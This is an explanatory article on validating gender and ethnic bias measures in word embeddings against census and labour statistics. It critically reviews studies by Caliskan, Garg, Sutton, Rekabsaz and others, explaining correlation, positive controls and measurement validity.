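# Census and labour statistics as a check on gender and ethnic bias in word embeddings

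## Word embeddings, official counts and positive controls

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, which a program computes from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Engineers developed embeddings for practical jobs such as search and translation, but the numbers also reflect how people wrote about women, men and ethnic groups. If the numbers for "nurse" are closer to those for "she" than to those for "he", the difference comes from the text and may also reflect the society that produced it.

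Researchers need outside evidence to draw conclusions about a society from its text. They can't look up how strongly a culture links nursing with women, but they can look up how many nurses are women, because governments count workers by occupation and sex. Since about 2017, researchers have therefore compared embedding measurements with official employment statistics and taken agreement between the two as a sign that the measurements reflect something real about the society.

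### How a program turns text into numbers

*Speciesism in everyday language*, a study of how people write about animals, explains the training with the sentence "please put the knife on the table". The program removes "knife" and tries to predict it from the words on either side. At first its predictions are little better than chance. After each attempt it adjusts its numbers slightly to make "knife" more probable next time, then moves on to another gap. By the end of a large collection of text, every word has a list of numbers, called a vector. "Fork" fits many of the same gaps as "knife", so their vectors end up similar.

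Word2vec, a widely used program of this kind, works through the text one small window of words at a time. Its main alternative, GloVe, first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together in the whole collection, then fits the vectors to those counts. *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders*, a study of twenty years of Kenyan news, used word2vec to check its GloVe results, on the expectation that the two would perform similarly.

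Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* that synonyms rarely occur together, yet get similar vectors because they appear near the same words. Embeddings can therefore pick up a stereotype that a text never states. For example, if a newspaper uses similar words in its sentences about nurses and its sentences about women, the vectors for "nurse" and "women" can end up close even if it never prints that nursing is women's work.

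### Cosine similarity, distance and embedding bias

Durrheim and colleagues report that a vector usually contains between 200 and 500 numbers, which is too many to draw. The invented example below uses two numbers per word, which is enough to show the arithmetic. Each vector is an arrow of length 1 from the origin of a graph.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "she" (0.60, 0.80) | Cosine with "he" (0.80, 0.60) | Distance to "she" | Distance to "he" |
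|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.936 | 0.800 | 0.358 | 0.632 |
| engineer | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.800 | 0.936 | 0.632 | 0.358 |

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows. It runs from 1, when they point the same way, through 0, when they are at right angles, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. For arrows of length 1, it equals the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For "nurse" and "she" that gives 0.28 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.80 = 0.936. Distance is the length of the straight line between the two tips, so a small distance corresponds to a large cosine.

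Embedding bias is the difference between a word's closeness to one group and its closeness to another. Measured by distance, "nurse" scores 0.632 − 0.358 = 0.274, where a positive number means closer to "she". "Engineer" scores −0.274. "Bias" here means only that a word is closer to one group than to the other, whether or not that difference is unfair.

Researchers use lists of group words because a measurement based on a single pair of pronouns would be fragile. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) average the vectors of all the words for women into one vector, do the same for men, and measure each occupation's distance to the two averages. Using cosines instead of distances made little difference, as the two versions of the score correlated above 0.95 in most cases.

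### Official occupational shares

Most of the official figures compared with the embeddings come from three American sources. In the decennial census, the government counts the whole population every ten years. Up to 1930 census takers asked every household their more detailed questions, but by 2000, according to the *Summary Brief American Community Survey* (2020), only one household in six received the "long form" that contained them. The American Community Survey, a large rolling survey, replaced the long form. The Census Bureau's *survey differences*, a comparison from about 2009, gives the American Community Survey's size as roughly 3 million addresses a year. The Current Population Survey is a monthly survey that produces the official unemployment rate. It asks more detailed questions about work but covers far fewer addresses (about 73,000 around 2009).

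An official occupational share is the percentage of workers in an occupation who belong to a given group. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, which draws on the Current Population Survey, 1,449,000 women worked full time as registered nurses in 2000. The Bureau's total for both sexes was 1,592,000, so the share of women was 91.0%. Some researchers instead subtract the percentage of men from the percentage of women, which would give a gap of 82 points. This changes the scale but not the correlations described below.

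Researchers also have to match the words to the rows of the table. This is fairly easy for "nurse" but harder for "engineer", because the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists civil engineers (21.8% women in 2025), mechanical engineers (11.2%) and a dozen other kinds separately, while newspapers often just write "engineer". Garg and colleagues merged such rows by hand.

### Correlation: r and r²

Once each occupation has a share and a bias score, the correlation, r, measures how closely the two follow a straight line. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when there is no straight-line relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Suppose that women make up 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the workers in five occupations, whose embedding bias scores are −0.2, 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The scores mostly rise with the share of women, though the occupation at 50% scores lower than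 the one at 30%, and r is 0.9.

Squaring r gives r², here 0.81, which is the fraction of the variation in the scores that a straight line through the points accounts for. The other 19% is in the residuals, the gaps between the actual scores and the line. At 50% women the line gives a score of 0, and the invented occupation scored −0.1, so its residual is −0.1, which means it is closer to men in the text than the head count would suggest.

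The statistics r and r² are easy to confuse. Durrheim and colleagues report the same result from Garg and colleagues as r = .50 in one passage and r² = .50 in another. The original is r² = .50, which corresponds to an r of about .71. An r of .50 would mean that the line accounts for only a quarter of the variation, rather than half.

A high r also does not rule out a lean that affects all occupations equally. Subtracting 0.5 from all five invented scores makes every occupation lean towards men, including the one where 90% of workers are women, but the correlation is still 0.9. The correlation measures whether occupations come in the right order with roughly the right spacing. To detect a shared lean, a researcher has to check the line's score at the point where the numbers of women and men are equal.

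### What a positive control can show

Before trusting a test for lead in drinking water, a laboratory technician adds a known quantity of lead to a clean sample and tests it. This sample is called a positive control. If the test does not react, something is wrong, perhaps a spoiled chemical or a faulty instrument, and a "no lead" result from a household tap can't be relied on. A reaction shows that the test can detect lead at that concentration.

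The technician still doesn't know whether every other reading is right. The test might also react to copper, which would make some of the household positives false. It might miss lead at a tenth of the concentration, or detect it reliably but give the wrong quantity. Each of these faults needs its own check. For example, a water sample known to contain copper and no lead would show whether the test reacts to copper.

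Researchers use occupations to check embedding scores because official statistics record who works in each job. If a score cannot distinguish jobs held mostly by women from jobs held mostly by men, there is little reason to trust it for adjectives such as "intelligent", for which no government keeps figures. Garg and colleagues call this comparison a "positive control", but caution that census proportions do not fully capture gender or ethnic associations.

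A control is useful only if a bad method can fail it, and some methods do fail this one. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2024) compared several published bias formulas with US employment statistics for 104 occupations, using the same word lists for every formula so that only the mathematics differed. Some formulas showed no correlation with employment. One, which Manzini and colleagues proposed in 2019, correlated strongly in the wrong direction. Bommasani and Liang found a fault in its definition. For two groups, it in effect *adds* a word's similarity to women and its similarity to men, when it should subtract one from the other. With the invented vectors in the table, such a formula would give "nurse" and "engineer" the same score, 1.736.

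### Counts, associations and validity

The comparison with the laboratory is imperfect because the known quantity in embedding research is not the quantity of interest. The technician adds a known amount of lead to check a test for lead. Embedding researchers have a count of people, but they want to measure the association between a group and a job in people's minds or in a culture's texts, which may not match the count.

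Women made up 84.9% of American librarians and media collections specialists in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the popular stereotype of a librarian is also a woman. Yet when Bommasani and Liang measured gender bias in English Wikipedia, "librarian" leaned towards men. Their explanation is that Wikipedia mostly discusses holders of high office, such as the Librarian of Congress, and most of them have been men. The score doesn't match the employment figures, but it may well reflect Wikipedia accurately.

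Whether an association in a word embedding counts as an error depends on the ground truth, meaning the outside data treated as the correct answer. Many computing tasks have an obvious ground truth. A handwriting recognition program, for example, can be checked against what the writer wrote. Bommasani and Liang state that bias measurement has no ground truth, which is why researchers build the measures, and that bias is always relative to some reference. A text that links nursing with women exactly in proportion to their share of nurses is unbiased relative to the workforce but heavily biased relative to an even split.

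Social scientists have long distinguished a measure's validity, the degree to which it captures the concept it is named after, from its reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree. A bathroom scale that always adds two kilograms is reliable but wrong. Embeddings are reasonably reliable. Training involves some randomness, so researchers train repeatedly and compare the results. Durrheim and colleagues cite one study in which "boyish" came out as masculine in all 25 repetitions. Repeated training cannot establish validity, however, because a systematic error would appear every time.

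Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this way of thinking into research on fairness in computing with *Measurement and Fairness*. Their main example is socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers may use income as a proxy, and then misjudge an artist who is wealthy but earns very little. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, supported by several kinds of evidence, two of which are directly relevant to the census comparison.

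A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other trusted measures of the same concept, and predictive validity if it predicts something related to that concept. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security. For example, two scores for the risk of reoffending may match closely because both rely on arrest records, which hides the difference between arrests and crimes.

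Official occupational shares are much better described as a fact related to the association in an embedding than as a measure of that association. Durrheim and colleagues classify the census comparison under predictive validity, as do Bommasani and Liang, who expect bias in text to correlate significantly but not perfectly with employment. If the share of women in a job measured the association itself, every residual would be an error in the embedding. If the share is only related to the association, a residual might be either an error or the stereotype that the researcher set out to find, and the correlation alone cannot show which.

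## The first test: occupation words and first names against official statistics

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan first checked word embeddings against employment figures in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a preprint posted in August 2016. *Science* published a revised version by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, in April 2017.

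Most of the paper concerns psychology. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words into categories. People are faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of an association. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors. Flower names were closer than insect names to pleasant words, European American first names were closer than African American ones to pleasant words, and men's names were closer than women's to words about careers. They reproduced every Implicit Association Test result they tried.

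In all of these cases they compared one measure of association with another. For jobs they could compare a measure of association with a head count instead, so they devised a second test to do this.

### The factual association test

The Word Embedding Factual Association Test needs a list of words, a known number for each word, and two lists of group words. For occupations, the known number is the official share of women. Each occupation gets a score:

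score = (mean similarity to female words − mean similarity to male words) ÷ standard deviation of the similarities to all the group words

The female words are "female", "woman", "girl", "sister", "she", "her", "hers" and "daughter", and the male words are their counterparts. Both lists come from an earlier psychological study, so the words were not chosen to suit the employment figures. The invented example below uses two female and two male words.

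| Occupation | "she" | "woman" | "he" | "man" | Difference of means | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.112 | 1.79 |
| clerk | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.022 | 1.79 |

"Nurse" has a mean similarity of 0.45 to the female words and 0.25 to the male words, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four similarities, which measures how widely they spread around their average, is 0.112. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 1.79.

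"Clerk" leans towards the female words by only a fifth as much, but it gets the same score because the spread of its similarities is also five times smaller. A high score therefore means that the female words are *consistently* closer than the male words, but not necessarily much closer. The score can only range from −2 to 2. With a single word on each side, every occupation would score either −2 or 2, so the test only works with longer lists.

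The last step uses a linear regression to test whether the scores predict the official shares. According to the paper, any other procedure for extracting the share from the vector would in principle also work.

### Fifty occupations

The test used ready-made GloVe vectors, which left fewer choices that could skew the result than training new ones would have. The vectors came from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages with about 840 billion words, and each consisted of 300 numbers. The official shares came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2015.

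The correlation between score and share was 0.90 across 50 occupations, so a straight line accounts for 81% of the variation. If scores and shares were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur by chance less than once in 10^18 tries. With only 50 occupations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94.

Both versions of the paper give the same correlation but describe it differently. In the preprint, Bryson and her co-authors write that they can "predict" the percentage of women, and they present the test as part of an argument that embeddings *necessarily* contain human bias. In *Science*, they write that the embeddings "correlate strongly" with the percentage, and they drop "necessarily" from the title. In an update to a blog post, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), Bryson said the journal's reviewers and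 editors had improved the work and that she and her co-authors were "slightly mortified by bits of the arxiv paper now".

The choice of occupations deserves a closer look. The ready-made vectors covered only single words, while many official job titles have two or more. The authors cut "chemical engineer" to "engineer", for example, and left out occupations for which no single word would do. The final list has clear cases such as "plumber", "electrician", "nurse" and "hairdresser", but also "worker", "officer", "examiner" and "specialist". An official share for "specialist" has to come from whichever specialists the table happens to list, and people writing on the web may have quite different ones in mind. (Matching job titles to official categories causes trouble well beyond this study.)

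Shortened titles create mismatches between the word and the figure, which should lower the correlation. Leaving out the awkward occupations removes the cases where a mismatch is most likely, which should raise it, so the net effect is unclear. The preprint calls its 50 occupations the "most relevant" ones without explaining how relevance was judged, and the published version omits the phrase.

The correlation also depends on how much the share of women varies across the chosen occupations. If the shares had varied half as much, with the same scatter around the line, the correlation would have been about 0.72 instead of 0.90, because the scatter would have been larger relative to the line's rise. A list that runs from plumbers to hairdressers will produce a higher correlation than a list of office jobs, which makes it hard to compare correlations between studies that used different occupations.

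Caliskan and colleagues also repeated their analyses with word2vec vectors from Google News, a collection about a tenth of the size. They report that the occupations' gender scores in the two sets of vectors correlated at 0.88, but they don't give the correlation between the Google News scores and official shares. If the 0.88 covers the same 50 occupations, that correlation must be above 0.58, which is reassuring, but it could still be well below 0.90. Garg and colleagues got a correlation of about 0.71 with a different list of occupations.

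### Fifty first names

The second factual test used first names that both women and men have, such as Kelly, Jamie, Jesse and Robin. Names in the 1990 census were sorted by the percentage of bearers who were women, and the most popular names in each ten-point band were selected. These names were scored in the same way as the occupations, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the census percentages.

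The correlation for names, 0.84, is lower than the one for occupations, which is slightly surprising because names should be the easier case. A web page about a woman called Tracy will usually refer to her as "she", whatever its author thinks of the name, so the text should follow the real numbers closely. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that the 1990 figures were too old. But the difference may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for names runs from about 0.73 to 0.91 and overlaps the one for occupations.

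Will Lowe, who helped with the study's significance tests, later wrote software for repeating the study and described it in *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)*. Lowe couldn't work out how the percentages in the published graph of names were calculated from the census file in the authors' archive. The file lists the percentage of all men and of all women who have each name, and a gender score that Lowe says was derived "somehow".

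The six scores printed in *Replication Replication*, a page that accompanies the software, all fit the formula (male % − female %) ÷ (male % + female %). For example, the file gives the name Adrian to 0.069% of men and 0.009% of women, and 0.060 ÷ 0.078 gives the listed score of 0.769. At those rates, about 11.5% of Adrians would be women in a population with equal numbers of women and men. The formula explains the listed scores, but it doesn't show whether the graph uses them.

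Lowe avoided the problem by using Social Security records for 1932 to 2012 instead of the census. The correlation was 0.855, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.91. This supports the original result but gives little support to the idea that old data had weakened it, since records running to 2012 improved the fit by less than 0.02. Lowe has not repeated the occupation test, and explains in *Alternative Statistics* that the shares of men and women in each job were not readily available.

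Dropping some names probably raised the correlation. Some first names, such as "Will", are also ordinary English words, and a word embedding gives each spelling a single vector that mixes all its uses. The researchers measured how far each name's vector lay from the average of all the name vectors, and dropped the 20% that lay furthest away. The rule takes no account of gender, so it could not have favoured names that fitted the census. But it removed the names on which the method was most likely to fail, and the paper gives no correlation for the full list. The correlation of 0.84 applies to names that mostly appear in text as names.

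### The "veridical" category

The abstract of the *Science* paper divides the associations it reports into three kinds. Some are morally neutral, such as the link between flowers and pleasantness. Others are "problematic", such as the link between African American names and unpleasantness. The rest, which concern the gender of occupations and first names, are "simply veridical", meaning true to the facts.

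They argue that text carries facts about the world. The program that produced the vectors used only the words around each word and no employment figures. The scores came from those vectors and sixteen everyday words for women and men. If the scores correlate with figures that a government agency collected separately, the information must have been in the text.

The correlation of 0.90 does not show how information about the gender makeup of occupations got into the word embeddings. People may write "she" near "nurse" because most of the nurses they write about are women, or a shared stereotype may shape both what people write and which careers they choose. Caliskan and colleagues describe the relationship between gender gaps in jobs and implicit biases as complex and possibly "mutually reinforcing", which would also be consistent with the correlation.

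Only evidence from outside the text can distinguish the three kinds of association. The vectors don't show whether the closeness of "nurse" to "she" reflects a fact, or whether the closeness of an African American name to unpleasant words reflects a prejudice. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Narayanan writes that algorithms "don't have a good way of telling these apart". He adds that a gender gap in an occupation can be a fact and still reflect a historical injustice, so an association may be both veridical and problematic.

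In *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)*, Bryson (2017) recalls someone saying that the paper had proved prejudices true. She replies that it showed only that some biases reflect some aspects of historical reality. Her counterexample is the strong implicit association between the left hand and badness, which persists although hardly anyone in Europe has believed for centuries that the left hand is bad.

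In the same post, Bryson suggests a broader hypothesis, that stereotypes may just be real regularities that society has decided to change. The two factual tests can't support a claim that broad, because they cover only the gender of jobs and names, for which official counts exist. There is no count of how pleasant an ethnic group is, and Bryson's own left-hand example is an association with no matching regularity.

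"Veridical" is too strong a word for a correlation, since r would still be 0.90 if web text exaggerated every occupation's gender imbalance twofold. There is also no natural way to convert the scores into percentages, because the formula limits them to between −2 and 2.

A separate dispute concerned the preprint's claim that bias is part of *meaning*. In a comment on Narayanan's post, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III accepted the correlation but doubted that "female" is part of the meaning of "nurse". Bryson answered that the meaning of a term is exactly the expectations people have for its use. Schmidt, in *Language is biased*, objected that the preprint too readily infers meaning from similarity between vectors. The comparison with official statistics does not depend on who is right, because text can contain evidence about who works as a nurse even if that evidence is not part of the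 word's meaning.

### British occupations

Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, made the comparison for 62 British occupations, using employment data from the Office for National Statistics. They too kept only occupations that a single word could describe. They trained their GloVe vectors on Wikipedia and an archive of international newswire reports, and took their group words from a dictionary psychologists use to analyse text.

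The correlation between a job's gender association and its actual balance of women and men was 0.57, though the paper later gives it as 53% without explaining the difference. The correlation is clearly positive, but a straight line now accounts for about a third of the variation instead of four fifths. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance in which occupations were selected, because the 95% interval around 0.57 reaches only to about 0.72.

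"Secretary" is one of the words that do not match the employment figures. It is among the words most associated with men, next to "engineer" and "surveyor", probably because news reports and encyclopaedia articles mention foreign secretaries and secretaries of state more often than the office secretaries counted in those figures.

Sutton and colleagues also ran what amounts to a negative control, a test in which the method should find nothing. They took the difference between the vectors for "himself" and "herself" as the direction of gender, removed that component from every word's vector, and measured the occupations again. The correlation with the employment figures fell to 0.178, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with 62 occupations. The original agreement therefore depended on gender information in the vectors, not on some other feature that varied with the share of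 women in each occupation.

### Direct co-occurrence in Wikipedia

Cosine similarity can reflect associations other than gender. In *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2021) identified the context words that contributed most to the gender scores of particular jobs. These words included "midwife" and "matron" for "nurse", and "commanded" and "enlisted" for "captain". "Nurse" is close to the female words partly because both appear near "midwife", which is gender-neutral by its dictionary definition.

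Rekabsaz and colleagues proposed to measure how often an occupation appears directly alongside words such as "she" and "woman". Plain counts are unreliable because many related words never appear in the same short stretch of text. The researchers instead used word2vec, which learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. By combining the first vector for "nurse" with the second vector for "she", they could estimate how likely the two words are to occur together, even if the pair is rare.

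The first test compared both approaches on English Wikipedia, using one list of 40 American occupations with Department of Labor figures and another of 96 with census figures for 2015. The table gives the correlations with the share of women in each occupation. "Adjusted counts" measure how often two words occur together, relative to what chance would produce.

| Source of the measurement | Cosine, 40 jobs | Direct, 40 jobs | Cosine, 96 jobs | Direct, 96 jobs |
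|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| GloVe | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Adjusted counts | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Direct co-occurrence did better in five of the six comparisons, though several of the gaps are small for lists of this length. The GloVe figures are close to Sutton and colleagues' British result of 0.57, even though the jobs and statistics behind them are American. The weaker fit therefore probably has more to do with Wikipedia and newswire text than with Britain.

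Other researchers have found less difference between the approaches. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) repeated both of Caliskan and colleagues' factual tests with a co-occurrence measure, word2vec and GloVe, and the three gave similar correlations. In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues trained a small language model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and examined its word vectors during training. Early on, the gender scores of 54 occupations mostly reflected how common each word was. The scores' correlation with American labour statistics then rose to about 0.40 and stayed there, compared with 0.33 for co-occurrence counts from the same text.

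Rekabsaz and colleagues treat the higher correlations as a point in favour of their measure. That makes sense if the aim is to recover who does which job, but it is less obvious for a study of stereotypes. The contexts that "nurse" shares with "midwife" may be part of how readers picture a nurse, so a measure that ignores them could match the census better while missing some of the association. Rekabsaz and colleagues accept that the choice depends on how researchers define bias. They suggest that it might be right to include indirect links through clothes when measuring how strongly a culture links girls with pink.

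### Countries and American states

The comparisons so far rank occupations within one body of text, but Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues ranked places in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019). They collected English-language tweets from 2018 and trained separate word2vec vectors for each of 99 countries, each of the 50 American states, and Washington, D.C. For each place, they measured how strongly sets of words on a theme, such as government or the workplace, were associated with women or men. They then compared these associations with official and other published statistics on gender gaps.

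Countries where words about government leaned more towards women tended to score higher on the World Economic Forum's index of women's political empowerment (r² = 0.28). The strongest result among American states was that women earned less relative to men where words such as "dangerous" and "toxic" leaned more towards women (r² = 0.51). Friedman and colleagues connect this to a theory that men assert dominance when they feel their masculinity is threatened, but the correlation doesn't test that explanation.

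The same comparison with four sets of randomly chosen words never gave an r² above 0.09, which is good evidence that the themes matter. The individual figures need more caution. The two main tables contain more than 200 pairings of a theme with a statistic, so some would look strong by luck. A program also picked the best-fitting words in each set using a fifth of the places, and those places were then included in the final calculation, which tends to inflate r². And in many of the 99 countries, people who tweet in English are an unusual minority.

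In the comparison closest to the occupation test, the gender lean of workplace words had an r² of 0.27 with women's position in professional and technical jobs, but only 0.08 with their participation in the labour force as a whole. Tweets about work may well concern office and professional jobs more than farm work or cleaning. If so, the vectors would contain little information about most of the women included in the labour-force figure.

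## A century of American text checked against the census

Few surveys recorded what Americans thought about women's work in 1910, but books from that decade survive, and the census recorded who did which job. Garg and colleagues used census occupation data to check word vectors trained on each decade's books from 1910 to 1990, then used the same vectors to study how attitudes had changed.

### The relative norm distance

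Garg and colleagues call their score the relative norm distance ("norm" is the mathematical term for a vector's length). They average twenty words for each gender and subtract the distances:

score = distance to the men's average − distance to the women's average

A positive score means the occupation is closer to the words for women. Half the words on each list are family words, such as "mother" and "nephew", and the rest are pronouns and general words, such as "she" and "man". The women's list contains "femen" where one would expect "females", but one odd word in twenty probably makes little difference to the average.

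The census measure is also a subtraction:

difference = percentage of women − percentage of men

The measure of an occupation's gender balance runs from −100 (no women) to 100 (no men), with 0 for an even split. The figures come from IPUMS, a University of Minnesota collection of census data that sorts every decade's jobs into the same 1950 categories.

### Sixty-six occupations in Google News

For the present day, Garg and colleagues used ready-made word2vec vectors from about 100 billion words of Google News, and 66 occupations with figures for 2015. The r² was 0.499, so the census difference accounts for half of the variation in the scores. The fitted line is:

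score = 0.0007 × difference − 0.0118

| Women in the occupation | Difference | Calculation | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −80 | −0.0560 − 0.0118 | −0.0678 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 − 0.0118 | −0.0118 |
| 90% | 80 | 0.0560 − 0.0118 | 0.0442 |

Garg and colleagues point out that the line gives evenly split occupations a score close to zero. They conclude that the score matches the size of the gender imbalance as well as its direction. The constant still shows a slight lean towards men, since its 95% interval, −0.021 to −0.002, just excludes zero. Taken literally, the line gives a score of zero to an occupation in which about 58% of the workers are women.

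The line predicts the scores of individual occupations poorly. The regression results in the appendix imply that a typical occupation lies about 0.035 above or below the line, which is as much as the predicted score changes when the share of women changes by about 25 percentage points. An evenly split occupation could easily have the score predicted for one that is a quarter or three quarters women.

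The fit held when the researchers kept only 29 professional occupations, such as nurse, engineer and judge (r² = 0.595), so it does not depend on the contrast between manual trades and office jobs.

### A separate test for each decade

For the historical test, Garg and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had trained separately for each decade on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. They fitted a line to each of the nine decades. The last column of the table below gives the share of women that corresponds to a score of −0.05 on each line.

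| Decade | r² | Predicted score of an evenly split job | Share of women at a score of −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 0.233 | −0.042 | 33% |
| 1920 | 0.224 | −0.045 | 41% |
| 1930 | 0.287 | −0.031 | 17% |
| 1940 | 0.205 | −0.036 | 27% |
| 1950 | 0.210 | −0.049 | 47% |
| 1960 | 0.282 | −0.043 | 38% |
| 1970 | 0.183 | −0.034 | 5% |
| 1980 | 0.257 | −0.034 | 14% |
| 1990 | 0.123 | −0.028 | none |

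Scores and shares are clearly related in every decade, but much less closely than in Google News. In the same test, vectors made by compressing a table of word counts, instead of by predicting missing words, tracked the shares slightly more closely overall, with r² between 0.20 and 0.37.

The lean towards men is much larger here than in Google News. Garg and colleagues note that even occupations with equal numbers of women and men are closer to the words for men. A single line fitted to all nine decades has a slope of about 0.00025 per percentage point of women and a constant of −0.0378, so an occupation in which every worker is a woman would score about −0.013, still closer to the words for men. The lines fitted to each decade separately also give such an occupation a negative score.

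In a November 2017 preprint, Garg and colleagues had written that each decade's line passed approximately through the origin, which would mean no lean. They then used the logarithm of the share instead of the plain difference. Women were a minority in most of the occupations, so the prediction for an even split depends heavily on the shape of the line the researcher chooses.

Garg and colleagues also argue that the relationship stayed the same over time. Fitting a single line to all decades gives an r² of 0.236, and adding a separate term for each decade raises it only to 0.298. They infer that a given score corresponds to about the same percentage of women in any decade. The preprint included an example, since dropped, in which a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% women.

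The published lines do not support this inference. A score of −0.05 corresponds to an almost even split between men and women on the 1950 line, and to an occupation with hardly any women on the 1970 line. On the 1990 line, even an occupation with no women scores −0.044, so none would score as low as −0.05. With 638 pairs of scores and shares, chance would almost never produce an improvement as large as the one from 0.236 to 0.298.

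In another check that supports the same conclusion, the researchers predicted each decade's scores with a line fitted to the other eight decades. For 1940, this line did almost as well as a line fitted to 1940 itself. For 1990, its mean squared error was 38% larger than that of the decade's own line, which is worse than ignoring the census and giving every occupation the decade's average score.

The rough order of occupations holds across the century. The vectors for 1950 and for 1990 both tend to place jobs with more women closer to the words for women. But a researcher cannot convert a score of −0.05 from an old text into a share of women without a line fitted to data from that decade.

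### The positive control

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that text from 1910 may not fully reflect the popular attitudes of 1910. They reply that the scores still track the census, which they call "a positive control that the embedding is still capturing meaningful patterns". But they add that this control may also be limited, because a group's share of the workers "does not fully capture gender or ethnic associations, even in the present day".

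The reasoning behind the control is sound within limits. If a decade's books were too few, too badly scanned or too eccentric to contain information about society, vectors trained on them would not rank occupations in anything like the census order. The vectors do, so the books contain information about who did which work. Even the r² of 0.123 for 1990 is enough, since a positive control only has to show that the method can detect something.

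However, the objection was about whose attitudes the books express. The control can rule out meaningless text, but not an unrepresentative group of writers. Suppose every author in 1910 came from a few wealthy families whose opinions of working women were unlike everyone else's. Those authors would still have known that most nurses were women, so vectors trained on their books would still have passed the test.

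In *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, Jones, Amin and colleagues (2019) used decade vectors from the same public source, trained on Google Books. University libraries chose the books in the underlying collection, which number about 5.2 million, or roughly 4% of all those ever published. Jones and colleagues caution that people who write books are not typical of the population, since most people never write one, but add that books may still influence people who would never write one.

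### Weaker agreement in other vectors

Garg and colleagues write in the main article that they validated the Google News result with vectors from Common Crawl and Wikipedia. The results for those vectors, which are in the appendix, are much weaker. All the rows below use the same score and group words, and the first three also use the same 66 occupations.

| Vectors | r² | Predicted score of an evenly split job (95% interval) |
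|---|---|---|
| Google News, word2vec | 0.499 | −0.012 (−0.021 to −0.002) |
| Common Crawl, GloVe | 0.149 | 0.000 (−0.004 to 0.004) |
| Wikipedia, GloVe | 0.105 | 0.010 (0.002 to 0.018) |
| Books, all decades, word2vec | 0.236 | −0.038 (−0.040 to −0.035) |

All four correlations are statistically significant, so the method passes the positive control each time. But in the Wikipedia vectors the census accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. An evenly split occupation leans towards men in Google News but towards women in Wikipedia. If this lean (the constant) measured prejudice in the text, Wikipedia would be prejudiced in favour of women, which seems unlikely.

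The Common Crawl figure is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 test by Caliskan and colleagues, who also used GloVe vectors from Common Crawl but found a correlation of 0.90 (an r² of about 0.81). The gap is far too large to be explained by chance in the selection of occupations, and the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Caliskan and colleagues | Garg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | GloVe, Common Crawl, 840 billion words | GloVe, Common Crawl, size not given |
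| Group words | 8 for each gender, 2 of them family words | 20 for each gender, 10 of them family words |
| Score | Difference in mean cosine similarity, divided by the spread | Difference in distance to two averages |
| Occupations | 50 | 66 |
| Official figures for 2015 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | IPUMS census data |
| r² | about 0.81 | 0.149 |

Neither paper isolates the cause, but Bommasani and Liang compared both formulas on the same recent word2vec vectors, word lists and 104 occupations. Caliskan and colleagues' formula gave a rank correlation of 0.505 with the 2010 census, slightly below the 0.553 for Garg and colleagues' distance score. So the Caliskan formula has no general advantage, although it might have one in GloVe vectors.

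The choice of occupations may matter more. Caliskan and colleagues left out jobs that no single word could describe. The full list that Garg and colleagues drew on includes "retired", "student", "official" and "sales", which are poor names for occupations. But the same kind of list gave a good fit in Google News, so awkward words can't be the whole explanation. To find the cause, someone would have to start from one study and change one thing at a time until the result matched the other.

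### Two averages that rise together

Besides comparing occupations, Garg and colleagues compare decades by plotting the average score of all the occupations next to the average census difference. The average score moved steadily towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s as women entered more occupations, and the two curves lie close together.

Later researchers have treated this as validating the method. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025), which measures changing stereotypes in Japanese text, cites it as evidence that changes in scores closely matched changes in the share of women in those occupations. But the plot has only one average per decade, so it can't show whether the occupations that women entered were the ones whose scores rose.

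Nine pairs of averages are weak evidence when both series have a trend, because almost any two series with trends correlate, even if they are unrelated. For example, the price of an American postage stamp also rose between 1950 and 1990, and it would correlate well with either series.

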